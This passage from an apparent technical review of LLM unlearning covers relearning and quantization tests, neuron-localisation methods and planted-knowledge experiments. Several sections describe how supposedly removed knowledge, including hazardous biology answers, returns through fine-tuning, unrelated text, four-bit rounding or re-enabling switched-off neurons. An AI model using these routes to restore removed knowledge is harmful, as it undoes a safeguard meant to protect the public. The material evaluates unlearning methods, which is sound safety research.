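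$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had lowered retain accuracy by no more than 5 per cent. Allowing a larger drop often didn't reduce recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower retain accuracy to 25 per cent, most of the forgotten years came back.

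A model that was never trained on the facts being tested can still have a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess some answers correctly. Deeb and Roger gave the extra training to a model that had never learned any of their invented birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2 per cent, a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. If the original model scored 90 per cent, this model's recovery rate would be 35 per cent.

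In the one exception, they fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods, about what we would expect if nothing had survived. Facts from a short fine-tuning run may therefore be much easier to remove than facts from pretraining. This is only one dataset, but it is a reason to be cautious about TOFU, where models also learn the facts through fine-tuning.

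Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model they knew still contained the facts. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82 per cent. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83 per cent, so the test can detect at least knowledge hidden in this way.

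### Training on unrelated text

Recovery after training on unrelated text is the hardest kind to explain as new learning, and usually the weakest. To measure it, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then trained the model further on various texts, gave it 100 prompts ending in "Anthony", and counted how often it produced the pair.

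| Relearning text | Pair returned, per cent |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100 |
| Women's names in English | 20 |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9 |
| Gibberish | 9 |
| None | 0 |

None of these texts taught the model to put "Mark" after "Anthony". Even gibberish brought some of the memory back, though only nine times in 100. Stronger memories were also easier to restore. In a related test with text that stopped at "Anthony", 17 training steps always restored the pair if it had appeared seven times in the original data, 23 per cent of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

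The women's names led to more recovery than the Japanese text even though they did not include "Anthony", perhaps because they looked more like the forgotten lists. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) supports this explanation. It finds that a shared topic plays only a limited part in recovery and that shared sentence structure matters more. Breaking up the repetitive structure of the forget set consistently reduced recovery and made forgetting faster. If a benchmark is made of similar questions, harmless questions in the same form could therefore undo the unlearning.

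Weak recovery after training on unrelated text can also make a method look better than it is. Xu and colleagues report a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting with WAGLE, a method that updates only the weights estimated to be most influential. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5. But this test did not include training on the forget set, which had been the most effective relearning text in their other experiments. Retain-set accuracy also fell by 14 points, so the damage extended beyond the target.

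### Methods built to resist relearning

Some newer methods prepare for relearning during the unlearning itself. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a second copy of the model on the forget set, as an attacker would. They use this copy to work out which weight changes would damage the returning knowledge, and apply those changes to the main model, except any that would also make it worse on retain text. Skipping those changes accounts for most of the improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also simulates an attacker.

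Sondej's group scored each method after a fixed amount of relearning and compared the score with that of a model that had the same relearning but no unlearning. They reported a 40 per cent advantage for MUDMAN over TAR, although they had removed TAR's first stage to simplify the comparison. They also tuned each method, over hundreds of trials, against the relearning procedure used to score it. The result therefore shows resistance to a known attack, whereas another attacker might choose a different learning rate or train for longer.

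Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning settings can matter. They attacked a model protected by RepNoise, which scrambles internal states to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the unprotected model. Sondej and colleagues leave open whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover, and suggest Deeb and Roger's test as a way to find out.

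### Why rounding the weights can undo unlearning

Compression can bring back unlearned knowledge without any relearning text. Developers often store each weight in four or eight bits instead of 16 so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the group that proposed NPO) tests the effect on models unlearned on MUSE. For methods with a retain loss, the share of target knowledge remaining rose from an average of 21 per cent to 83 per cent after rounding to four bits. The table gives word overlap when the models continue passages from the Harry Potter books.

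| Model | Before rounding | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retain text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, held close to the original on retain text | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
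| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row is not a success, since gradient ascent alone also reduced the score on retained knowledge to zero.

The score of the retrained reference, again the important control, hardly changed, so rounding alone does not make a model recite Harry Potter. These figures come from the simplest kind of rounding, which uses no text, so everything the compressed models recited must have come from the unlearned weights. Compression therefore gives clearer evidence of leftover knowledge than most relearning tests.

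Zhang and colleagues trace the effect to the size of the edits. Unlearning typically uses a small learning rate and a retain loss, both of which keep the weights close to where they were. Rounding to $N$ bits replaces each weight $w$ in a block with the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.0856, the four-bit step is 0.0856/8, or 0.0107. A weight of 0.0300 is 2.80 steps, which rounds to 3 steps, or 0.0321. If unlearning moves the weight to 0.0301, it is 2.81 steps and still rounds to 0.0321. The edit changes the rounded value only if it moves the weight across a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.0001 moves about 1 per cent of them (0.0001/0.0107) across one. The other 99 per cent round to the same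 values as they would have without unlearning.

With eight bits the step is 16 times smaller than with four, and about 15 per cent of the weights change. The unlearning can still survive, because each weight that crosses a boundary moves by a whole step, which keeps the average movement about the same. The result is a noisy copy of the edit. In this example, the typical error per weight is about ten times the size of the edit at four bits and a little over twice its size at eight.

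One remedy is to make larger edits, but these can damage the model's other abilities. Zhang's group raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. With the gradient difference method, word overlap on the books then stayed at zero after four-bit rounding, but the model's scores fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness and from 6.7 to zero on factual questions. Other combinations did less damage, though the results were sensitive to the settings.

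### Edits designed to survive rounding

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, try to make edits large enough to survive compression without changing the whole network. They study NF4, a four-bit format whose levels are closest together near zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, they put the relevant gap between levels at about 0.00084 and find that existing methods make edits 47 to 828 times smaller.

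MANSU first estimates which feed-forward layers contribute most to the hazardous answers. It then trains only those layers, except for the weights that matter most to retained text, and enlarges every edit that is smaller than the quantization step. The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP's biology questions.

| Accuracy, per cent | Hazardous questions | Hazardous questions after rounding | MMLU |
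|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | not reported | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| SimNPO, main results | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| SimNPO, appendix | 24.3 | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

MANSU's forgetting survived rounding, but so did NPO's, with almost the same scores. The two sets of results for SimNPO are hard to reconcile. If the appendix is right, SimNPO caused far more forgetting than MANSU, preserved nearly as much general knowledge, and its forgetting also survived rounding.

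Sadhu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that knowledge returned in every gradient-based method. Across four tests of five such methods on the Llama model, accuracy did not rise after rounding in 13 of the 20 results. In some of those cases, the model was too damaged to have much left to recover. The changes are also small. The paper reports 100 hazardous test questions, so a change of four points would be four answers.

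The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The formal argument covers only weights near zero, about 65 per cent of those in the chosen layers, and the minimum edit of 0.00084 is only 70 per cent of the narrowest gap between levels. The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of the last step. In the main text, edits that are too small are enlarged, but in an appendix they are reset to zero. Thirty training steps at a learning rate of one millionth would typically move a weight by no more than about 0.00003, so nearly every edit would be too small. Enlarging these edits would increase them by a factor of at least 28, while resetting them would undo almost all of the training.

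Two of the paper's comparisons suggest that neither the minimum edit size nor the choice of layers explains why the knowledge did not return. After rounding, accuracy on hazardous questions still fell by 0.8 points without the minimum and by 2.4 points with randomly chosen layers. Both versions produced less forgetting and lowered MMLU accuracy more, so the minimum and the layer choice may be useful for other reasons. The main experiments don't include a relearning test, so they show at most that the forgetting survives compression.

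### Residue that the tests miss, and recovery that misleads

Yoon and colleagues treat recovery after fine-tuning or compression as a sign of suppression. This inference is convincing for Zhang's compressed models and for Deeb and Roger's unrelated facts, where new learning explains little or none of the recovery. It is less convincing when an experiment trains the model on the forget set without a control. Feng and colleagues' warning applies there, because a model can improve on held-out questions by learning how right answers tend to be written.

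In every design, failure to recover knowledge is weaker evidence than successful recovery. Xu and colleagues found that compression, adversarial prompts and worked examples in the prompt all failed on collapsed models that fine-tuning could still restore. Someone who tried only those three would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning can fail too. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

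The toy layer shows how a relearning test can mislead even with a proper control. Suppose training can change only the value vectors. The second edit set neuron 1's key to zero, so the neuron is never active and training on "Lena Orr lives in Oslo" cannot change its value vector. Only neuron 2 learns, at the same speed as in a network never trained on text about Lena Orr. The test would detect no residue, although the vector (2, 0) is still in the weights. The first edit deleted that vector but kept the key, so both neurons are active and the model relearns twice as fast. The test would indicate residue, but the model has kept only the ability to recognise Lena Orr's name, not her address.

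Sondej and colleagues found that the best weights to change were those that control whether a feed-forward neuron is active. They suspect that this works because training cannot update a neuron that has been switched off. If they are right, the model resists relearning partly because training cannot reach the stored content, and someone who identified the inactive neurons could try to switch them back on.

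## Finding task neurons by activation, attribution and ablation

A neuron has to be identified before anyone can switch it back on or delete it. Xu's remark about neurons specialising is ambiguous, because "this neuron specialises in coding" can mean that the neuron is active on code (activity), that the model needs it to write code (necessity), or that the model needs it for nothing else (exclusivity).

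Researchers can easily measure a neuron's activity by recording it while the model runs. To test whether the neuron is necessary for a task, they ablate it, which means switching it off and seeing how much worse the model does at the task. To test whether the neuron is exclusive to the task, they also check how the ablation affects everything else the model can do. In the toy layer, neuron 2 is active on "Lena Orr lives in", but Oslo still leads by 2 without it, so the answer doesn't depend on it. Deleting neurons is a good way to unlearn only if the neurons are both necessary and exclusive.

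### Scoring neurons by how active they are

Selective pruning starts from activity, since its score is the ratio of a neuron's importance on the forget set to its importance on the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots assume that a neuron conveys nothing at zero, where most activations cluster, and they tried four measures of importance. For activations $z_1,\dots,z_N$ with mean $\bar z$, these are

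$$I_{\text{freq}}=\frac{\#\{z_i>0\}}{N},\quad I_{\text{abs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum|z_i|,\quad I_{\text{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum z_i^2},\quad I_{\text{std}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum(z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

This example uses two invented neurons, each recorded on four tokens of code and four of ordinary text. Neuron A has activations of 0, 4, 0 and 0 on the code and 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 on the text. Neuron B has 1, 2, 1 and 2 on the code and 0, 1, 0 and 1 on the text.

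| Measure of importance | Neuron A: code / text = score | Neuron B: code / text = score |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is active | 0.25 / 1.00 = 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.50 = 2.0 |
| Average size | 1.00 / 0.50 = 2.0 | 1.50 / 0.50 = 3.0 |
| Root mean square | 2.00 / 0.51 = 3.9 | 1.58 / 0.71 = 2.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.73 / 0.10 = 17 | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.0 |

The first two measures would delete B before A, and the last two would delete A before B. There is no theoretical reason to prefer either order. Pochinkov and Schoots chose the average size because it worked most reliably in their tests. The choice mattered little for the feed-forward neurons of the OPT model but a lot for those of Galactica.

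### Removing the ability to write code

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to remove coding, a broad skill, while keeping ordinary language. They measured activations over 100,000 next-token predictions before each round of deleting feed-forward neurons. When OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, had lost about 80 per cent of its accuracy on code, it had also lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy on general text. The early deletions were more selective, reducing accuracy by 5 per cent on general text and about 35 per cent on code.

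As a group, the deleted neurons were necessary for predicting code, and they mattered much more for code than for other text. But they were not exclusive to code, since deleting them also seriously damaged the model's general ability, reducing its general accuracy by a fifth.

How well the two abilities separate depends on the model and on which part the researchers prune. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on general text.

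| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons separate the two abilities better in three of the four models. In Pythia there is no real difference, although the paper's text describes feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective there. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that Pythia differs because it was the only one of the four trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons at each training step. They had expected dropout to have the opposite effect, since it might encourage a network to spread each skill over redundant neurons. The models also differ in their training data and activation functions, so comparing these four can't establish that dropout is the cause.

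Narrower skills were harder to isolate. When the researchers tried to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, Python separated from those languages less well than code had from general text.

It is also unclear what the model lost. The test is next-token accuracy on code, and the 50 most common tokens in the Python data include line breaks, brackets and the word "License". Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the separation was slightly clearer on a measure that ignored these tokens. But Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether they removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle prompts that look like code.

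The method also worked on toxic language. Deleting 6.5 per cent of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic outputs from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent and raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5. Perplexity had risen by the same amount when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task vector.

In Llama 2, a newer model with seven billion weights, the same method was much less predictable. The first step removed half a per cent each of the feed-forward and attention neurons, which eliminated toxic outputs and lowered the MMLU score only from 33.6 to 33.0. After a second step, the MMLU score was zero and perplexity was above 100,000. The researchers suspect that the second step removed a few "critical" feed-forward neurons with very large activations. Comparing a neuron's activity on two datasets doesn't predict this damage, because the ratio doesn't measure the effect of removing the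 neuron.

Zero may also be the wrong value to set an ablated neuron's activation to. A neuron whose activation is about 5 on every input can't help distinguish one input from another, but setting it to zero removes about five times its value vector from a sum that later layers have adapted to. An ablation can therefore do great damage without removing any information about the task. Replacing each activation with its average would avoid this, but Pochinkov and Schoots found in early tests on attention neurons that it did not work well.

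### Attribution: which neurons raise the probability of a fact

Attribution measures how much a neuron contributes to one particular answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to facts such as the capital of Ireland. They used BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks and has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Let $a$ be a neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let $P(z)$ be the probability of the right answer when that activation is set to $z$ and nothing else is altered. Their score is

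$$\text{attribution}=a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha .$$

They raise the neuron from zero to its normal activation in small steps, 20 in practice, and add up the effect of each step on the answer. Using only the gradient at the normal activation could badly underestimate the neuron's importance. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 0.3 with the neuron at zero, climbs to 0.9 by half the normal activation and then stays flat. The gradient at the normal activation is zero, but the sum over all the steps is 0.6. For a single neuron, the integral is $P(a)-P(0)$, which is the drop in probability that ablating the neuron would cause. Attribution therefore estimates how necessary each neuron is individually.

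Dai's group kept the neurons that scored highly on most paraphrases of the same fact, because others might respond only to a prompt's wording. They compared this method with a simpler one that picked the most active neurons.

| | Most active neurons | Neurons chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 3.96 | 4.13 |
| Change in the right answer's probability when switched off | −1.5% | −29.0% |
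| Change when their activation is doubled | −1.3% | +31.2% |
| Average activation on text about the fact | 2.47 | 0.49 |
| Average activation on random text | 2.24 | −0.02 |
| Shared by two facts of the same kind | 2.85 | 1.23 |
| Shared by two facts of different kinds | 1.92 | 0.09 |

This is the clearest evidence that a neuron can be active without being necessary. The most active neurons were active on nearly everything, and the answer hardly depended on them. But the result isn't direct evidence against selective pruning, which divides by activity on the retain set and so would give such neurons a low score.

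The figure of about four neurons per fact reflects a choice of threshold, which Dai and colleagues adjusted until the average lay between two and five. Turning off all of a fact's identified neurons typically left the right answer with about 71 per cent of its original probability, so those neurons do not fully account for the fact. One explanation is that different sets of neurons can store the same fact, as Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) report, so the other sets still supply it when one is turned off.

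The evidence that these neurons are exclusive to one fact is even weaker. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared on average 1.23 of their roughly four neurons. Counting shared neurons is also an indirect test, because a neuron that narrowly misses the threshold for a second fact may still contribute to it. When Dai's group used these neurons to edit facts, they reported a "moderate influence on other knowledge".

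### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai's method to a rule of grammar rather than a fact. English requires "this horse" but "these horses". They found one neuron in BERT associated with the singular "this" and "that", and another with the plural "these" and "those". The method picked the plural neuron for every plural determiner-noun pair they tested and for none of the singular pairs. The neurons for this rule lay in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts and were about as concentrated.

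Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less probable, including "several" and "multiple", which weren't used to find it, so its effect is fairly general. But "scattered" also became less probable. That word is more common with plural nouns, though it is also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

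The more important result for unlearning is that the edits changed few of the model's decisions. The largest fall in accuracy in any test was from 100 to 94.8 per cent, on the main grammar test. For facts, Niu's group quote earlier results in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Producing a chosen new answer is harder than losing the old one, so these figures understate how useful editing the neurons could be for unlearning. Even so, it is hard to call a neuron necessary when the model usually gives the same answer without it.

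They also tested ROME, a method that rewrites feed-forward weights to change one fact. It almost always worked on the edited sentence but often failed on closely related ones. After they changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is" with "the capital of Canada". Across two models, the edits succeeded on at least 96 per cent of direct prompts, 24 to 34 per cent of reversed ones and 52 to 58 per cent of those reworded with a synonym. An ablation could likewise remove one wording of a fact and leave others intact, so a test of whether the ablated neurons are necessary needs several wordings.

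### Phone numbers and other private text

A fact can be worded in many ways, but a memorised phone number or poem has only one wording. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) treats the two as different kinds of memory for this reason. Verbatim text might be easier to locate because there are no paraphrases to account for, but it spans many tokens, and Dai's method scores only one token.

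*DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended attribution to whole sequences by adding up the per-token scores. The derivation is loose, because the probability of a sequence is a product and the derivative of a product is not the sum of the derivatives, but the sum is still a reasonable heuristic. To handle many sentences at once, the method finds the highest-scoring neurons for each sentence and switches off those that are selected most often.

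Researchers fine-tuned BERT on emails from the energy company Enron, then switched off 200 neurons, about 0.5 per cent of the total, to protect phone numbers. They measured exposure, which depends on the true number's rank when the model orders all possible numbers from most to least probable. Exposure rises by 1 each time that rank halves.

| | Exposure of phone numbers | Perplexity on other emails |
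|---|---|---|
| Trained on the emails | 15.74 | 3.07 |
| After switching off 200 neurons | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| Never trained on the emails | 1.58 | 25.23 |

The fall of 5.96 moved a typical number about 62 times further down the list, with almost no increase in perplexity. But the number still ranked about 290 times higher than in a model that had never trained on the emails. That model is not a proper retrained reference, which would have trained on the other emails and learned common area codes from them, so some of the gap may be legitimate.

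Switching off more neurons lowered exposure further, so the neurons previously left on also held some of the memory. It also raised perplexity. The location of the neurons that the method picked changed during training. After one pass through the emails, about 40 per cent were in the top layer, and after six passes about 80 per cent were in the deep layers. The results for names are hard to interpret, because Wu's group report scores of 1.21 and 1.15 on a measure whose maximum is 1.

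### Learned masks

A neuron's effect on its own may differ from its effect as part of a group. Suppose two neurons each supply enough of a signal for the model to recite a poem. Switching off either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but switching off both removes the poem. Learned masks get round this by adjusting many neurons at once. Each neuron's contribution is multiplied by a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1,

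$$y=\sum_i m_i\,f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i ,$$

and training changes only these numbers while the model's weights stay frozen.

Chang and colleagues trained each mask to preserve one memorised text with as few neurons as possible, then switched off the neurons that the mask favoured. They compared this with attribution and other methods on text that the models had memorised in pretraining. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tokens that Pythia-6.9B predicted correctly.

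| Method | Neurons switched off | Target text | Other memorised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 |
| Learned mask | 0.5% | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.1% | −16.9 | −2.3 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activation | 0.5% | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Every method did far better than chance, so the neurons they found are necessary to some degree, but none of the methods found neurons exclusive to the target text. Chang's group describe a trade-off in which the learned mask erases more and attribution does less harm to other text. Much of that trade-off comes from comparing equal numbers of neurons. At similar levels of erasure, the mask with 0.1 per cent of neurons did slightly less harm than attribution with 0.5 per cent. The methods ranked in broadly the same order when tested on text that the researchers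 had planted in known neurons.

Chang and colleagues also tested a method that switched off one neuron at a time and picked those with the largest effects. It was not the best at either erasing the target or preserving the rest, which suggests that interactions between neurons matter. In GPT-2 XL, switching off about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers erased much more of a text than switching off 300 in a single layer, except near the bottom of the network, where the single-layer ablation also badly damaged other memorised text.

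Removing the neurons for one text tended to harm the model's performance on related texts. Removing those for one postal address harmed other addresses, and removing those for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible harmed the other two. The method may have failed to find the neurons specific to each text, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. The second explanation seems more likely, because the other methods produced similar patterns of damage.

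If related texts share neurons, verbatim text follows the same pattern as skills and facts. The neurons for Python overlapped with those for other programming languages, and the neurons for one capital city overlapped with those for another. Neurons seem to specialise in kinds of material more than in single items, which would make it harder to fulfil a request to delete information about one person.

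In *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) present NeuMuter, an unlearning method that uses a learned mask to turn down neurons. They train the mask to make the model worse at predicting the forget text, with a penalty on the number of neurons turned down. They also train it to keep the model's predictions the same on "neighbour" texts, which they make by having BERT replace some of the words in the forget text. This should spare neurons that the model uses for grammar and general vocabulary.

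The final model turns down about 1 per cent of feed-forward neurons. In GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion weights, this removed memorised passages with little loss on other tasks, and average classification accuracy fell by 0.1 per cent in the largest model. These results support the claim that turning down 1 per cent of neurons is enough to stop the model reciting the text. Hou and colleagues go further and conclude that memorised data are stored in about 1 per cent of neurons. But the size of the penalty helps to determine that percentage, and a neuron can be necessary for reciting a text without storing it, for example because it responds to the opening words.

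Their results by layer show that a neuron's selection by the mask does not reliably indicate that it is necessary. The mask selected more neurons in the early layers, but in the model with 1.3 billion weights, applying it to the first ten layers lowered memorisation by only 2.3 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent when it was applied to later layers. They also turned neurons down instead of switching them off, because the same neurons are active on unrelated text.

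### Superposition and backup components

A general reason to expect neurons to have several functions is that a network can represent more things than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each one. Researchers call this superposition. For example, four neurons can represent six facts if each fact uses a different pair, but then no choice of neurons to delete would remove one fact without affecting others. Deleting neurons 1 and 2 destroys the fact that uses both, but it also removes half the support for four other facts and leaves only one untouched.

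Superposition can mix unrelated material in one neuron. Two addresses that share a neuron because both are addresses are not an example of this. The overlaps that Dai's and Chang's groups found were mostly between related items, so they are poor evidence for superposition. A reader in an online discussion of *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* pointed to more relevant evidence. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that many neurons seemed to represent one coherent concept on one dataset and a completely different concept on another. A neuron may therefore look exclusive only because of the retain set used.

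Backup components cause the opposite error, making a necessary neuron look unnecessary. Suppose a later layer of the toy network has a neuron that also favours Oslo, but is active only when neuron 1 is not. Deleting neuron 1 would activate this backup and leave the answer unchanged. Scoring neurons in the intact network would miss the backup, because its activation there is zero. Finding it would require deleting neuron 1 and measuring again.

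Pochinkov and Schoots got slightly better results at first when they ranked all the neurons once instead of measuring again after every step. But as they deleted more neurons, accuracy on code began to rise again. The scores from the intact model had evidently gone out of date, though the experiment doesn't show that backups were the cause.

They did not test whether further training would restore the coding ability, because of the cost. Such training could not easily revive the deleted neurons, because the weights into and out of each one are zero, which makes the gradients for those weights zero too. Any recovery would therefore have to use other neurons. Sondej and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lo, Cohen and Barez in which models quickly learned to represent a removed concept again in neurons with similar meanings.

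### Single weights instead of neurons

If a neuron has several functions, deleting individual weights might separate those functions better than deleting the whole neuron. A neuron in BERT has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, and deleting the neuron removes all of them. Deleting only the incoming weights that make it respond to addresses could leave its response to poems intact.

While developing MUDMAN, Sondej and colleagues compared neurons with individual weights as the unit for removing Python skill from a Pythia model with 14 million weights. The neuron version deleted the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on other text, much as selective pruning does. The weight version scored each weight by multiplying the activation before it by the activation after it. They call the weight version "dramatically better" and say this proves that neurons are too coarse a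 unit.

That conclusion is too strong. Sondej's group gives no figures, the model is tiny, and the two versions differ in both how they score importance and what they delete. The group also rejected both versions because gradients located the right weights more precisely. The result still fits Pochinkov and Schoots's finding that deleting whole attention heads separated code from text less well than deleting single attention neurons.

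Other recent work looks beyond individual feed-forward neurons. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025) argues that neuron-level edits often harm the model or fail to stop leaks. It instead uses sparse autoencoders, which represent the model's internal state as a combination of learned features, each meant to have a single meaning. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that searching for a few neurons per fact is too rigid and neglects attention. Attention may matter especially for verbatim text, because it connects the words already written to those that come next. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) studies attention weights in Pythia models for this reason.

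The evidence on neurons themselves comes mostly from older, smaller models. None of the ablation experiments described here used a model with more than seven billion weights, and many used BERT or GPT-2. Newer models such as Llama 3 have gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. One set produces a signal, and the other, the gate, controls how much of that signal gets through. Sondej and colleagues tested two gated models and found that the gate's weights were the best ones to change in both. An importance score designed for the older layers does not distinguish the gate from the signal it controls.

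## Experiments that plant knowledge in chosen weights

Nobody knows where training stored the content in an ordinary model, so nobody can say which localisation method is right. Scoring other methods against the neurons chosen by attribution is circular, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* (2026), because a high score would show only that two methods agree. Ablation doesn't settle the question either, because a model can depend on a neuron that doesn't store the content.

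Experimenters can know where a model stores some content if they choose the weights in advance, then train the content into them while keeping all the others frozen. Chang and colleagues did this to rank localisation methods, but they didn't unlearn the planted content. Three later studies did, and their main results seem to contradict one another. In one, unlearning in the weights that held the planted content worked no better than unlearning in random weights. In another, targeting the weights that held the content gave the best forgetting and the least leakage. In the third, the researchers could locate the planted facts almost perfectly, but they couldn't work out from this which weights to edit.

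### Tracing a fact and editing it

Doubts about localisation began with facts that nobody had planted. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined causal tracing, a method that had guided the choice of layers for ROME and similar editing methods. Causal tracing runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" twice, once normally and once with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". In one example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then copies the internal states from a few neighbouring layers of the normal run into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

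$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{normal}}-P_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the copied states raise the probability to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase's group traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and used ROME to rewrite each fact at various layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

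This result is limited as evidence against tracing, because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain once the layer was known. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less probable. In these tests the layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so a fact can be editable in places where the model doesn't store it.

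The experiment can't separate two explanations. The storage site may not matter for editing, or causal tracing may find the layers that a fact passes through rather than the weights that hold it. Deciding between them requires knowing where the fact is stored.

### The planted site against a random one

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a model on TOFU's 180 retained authors, which gave them a retrained reference. They then chose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and trained the other 20 authors into those vectors alone. They ran unlearning on the resulting model twice to remove the 20 authors, once changing only the planted vectors and once changing only an equally large random set elsewhere.

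They did this with two models, five random seeds and four forget losses: NPO, RMU, preference training towards "I don't know", and a form of gradient ascent that puts less weight on tokens to which the model already assigns low probability. The table gives the average area under the curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better.

| Forget loss | Llama 3.1 8B, planted vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors | OLMo2 7B, planted vectors | OLMo2 7B, random vectors |
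|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted vectors did better in four of the eight comparisons and the random vectors in the other four. On forget quality at 95 per cent utility, the planted vectors did better in five of eight. All 16 p-values were above 0.3. Five seeds are too few to prove that the two sites are equally good, but the largest gap in the table is 0.007, whereas changing the forget loss can change the area by up to 0.2. A smaller test on invented phone numbers and email addresses gave 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for random ones, a difference that was also within the noise.

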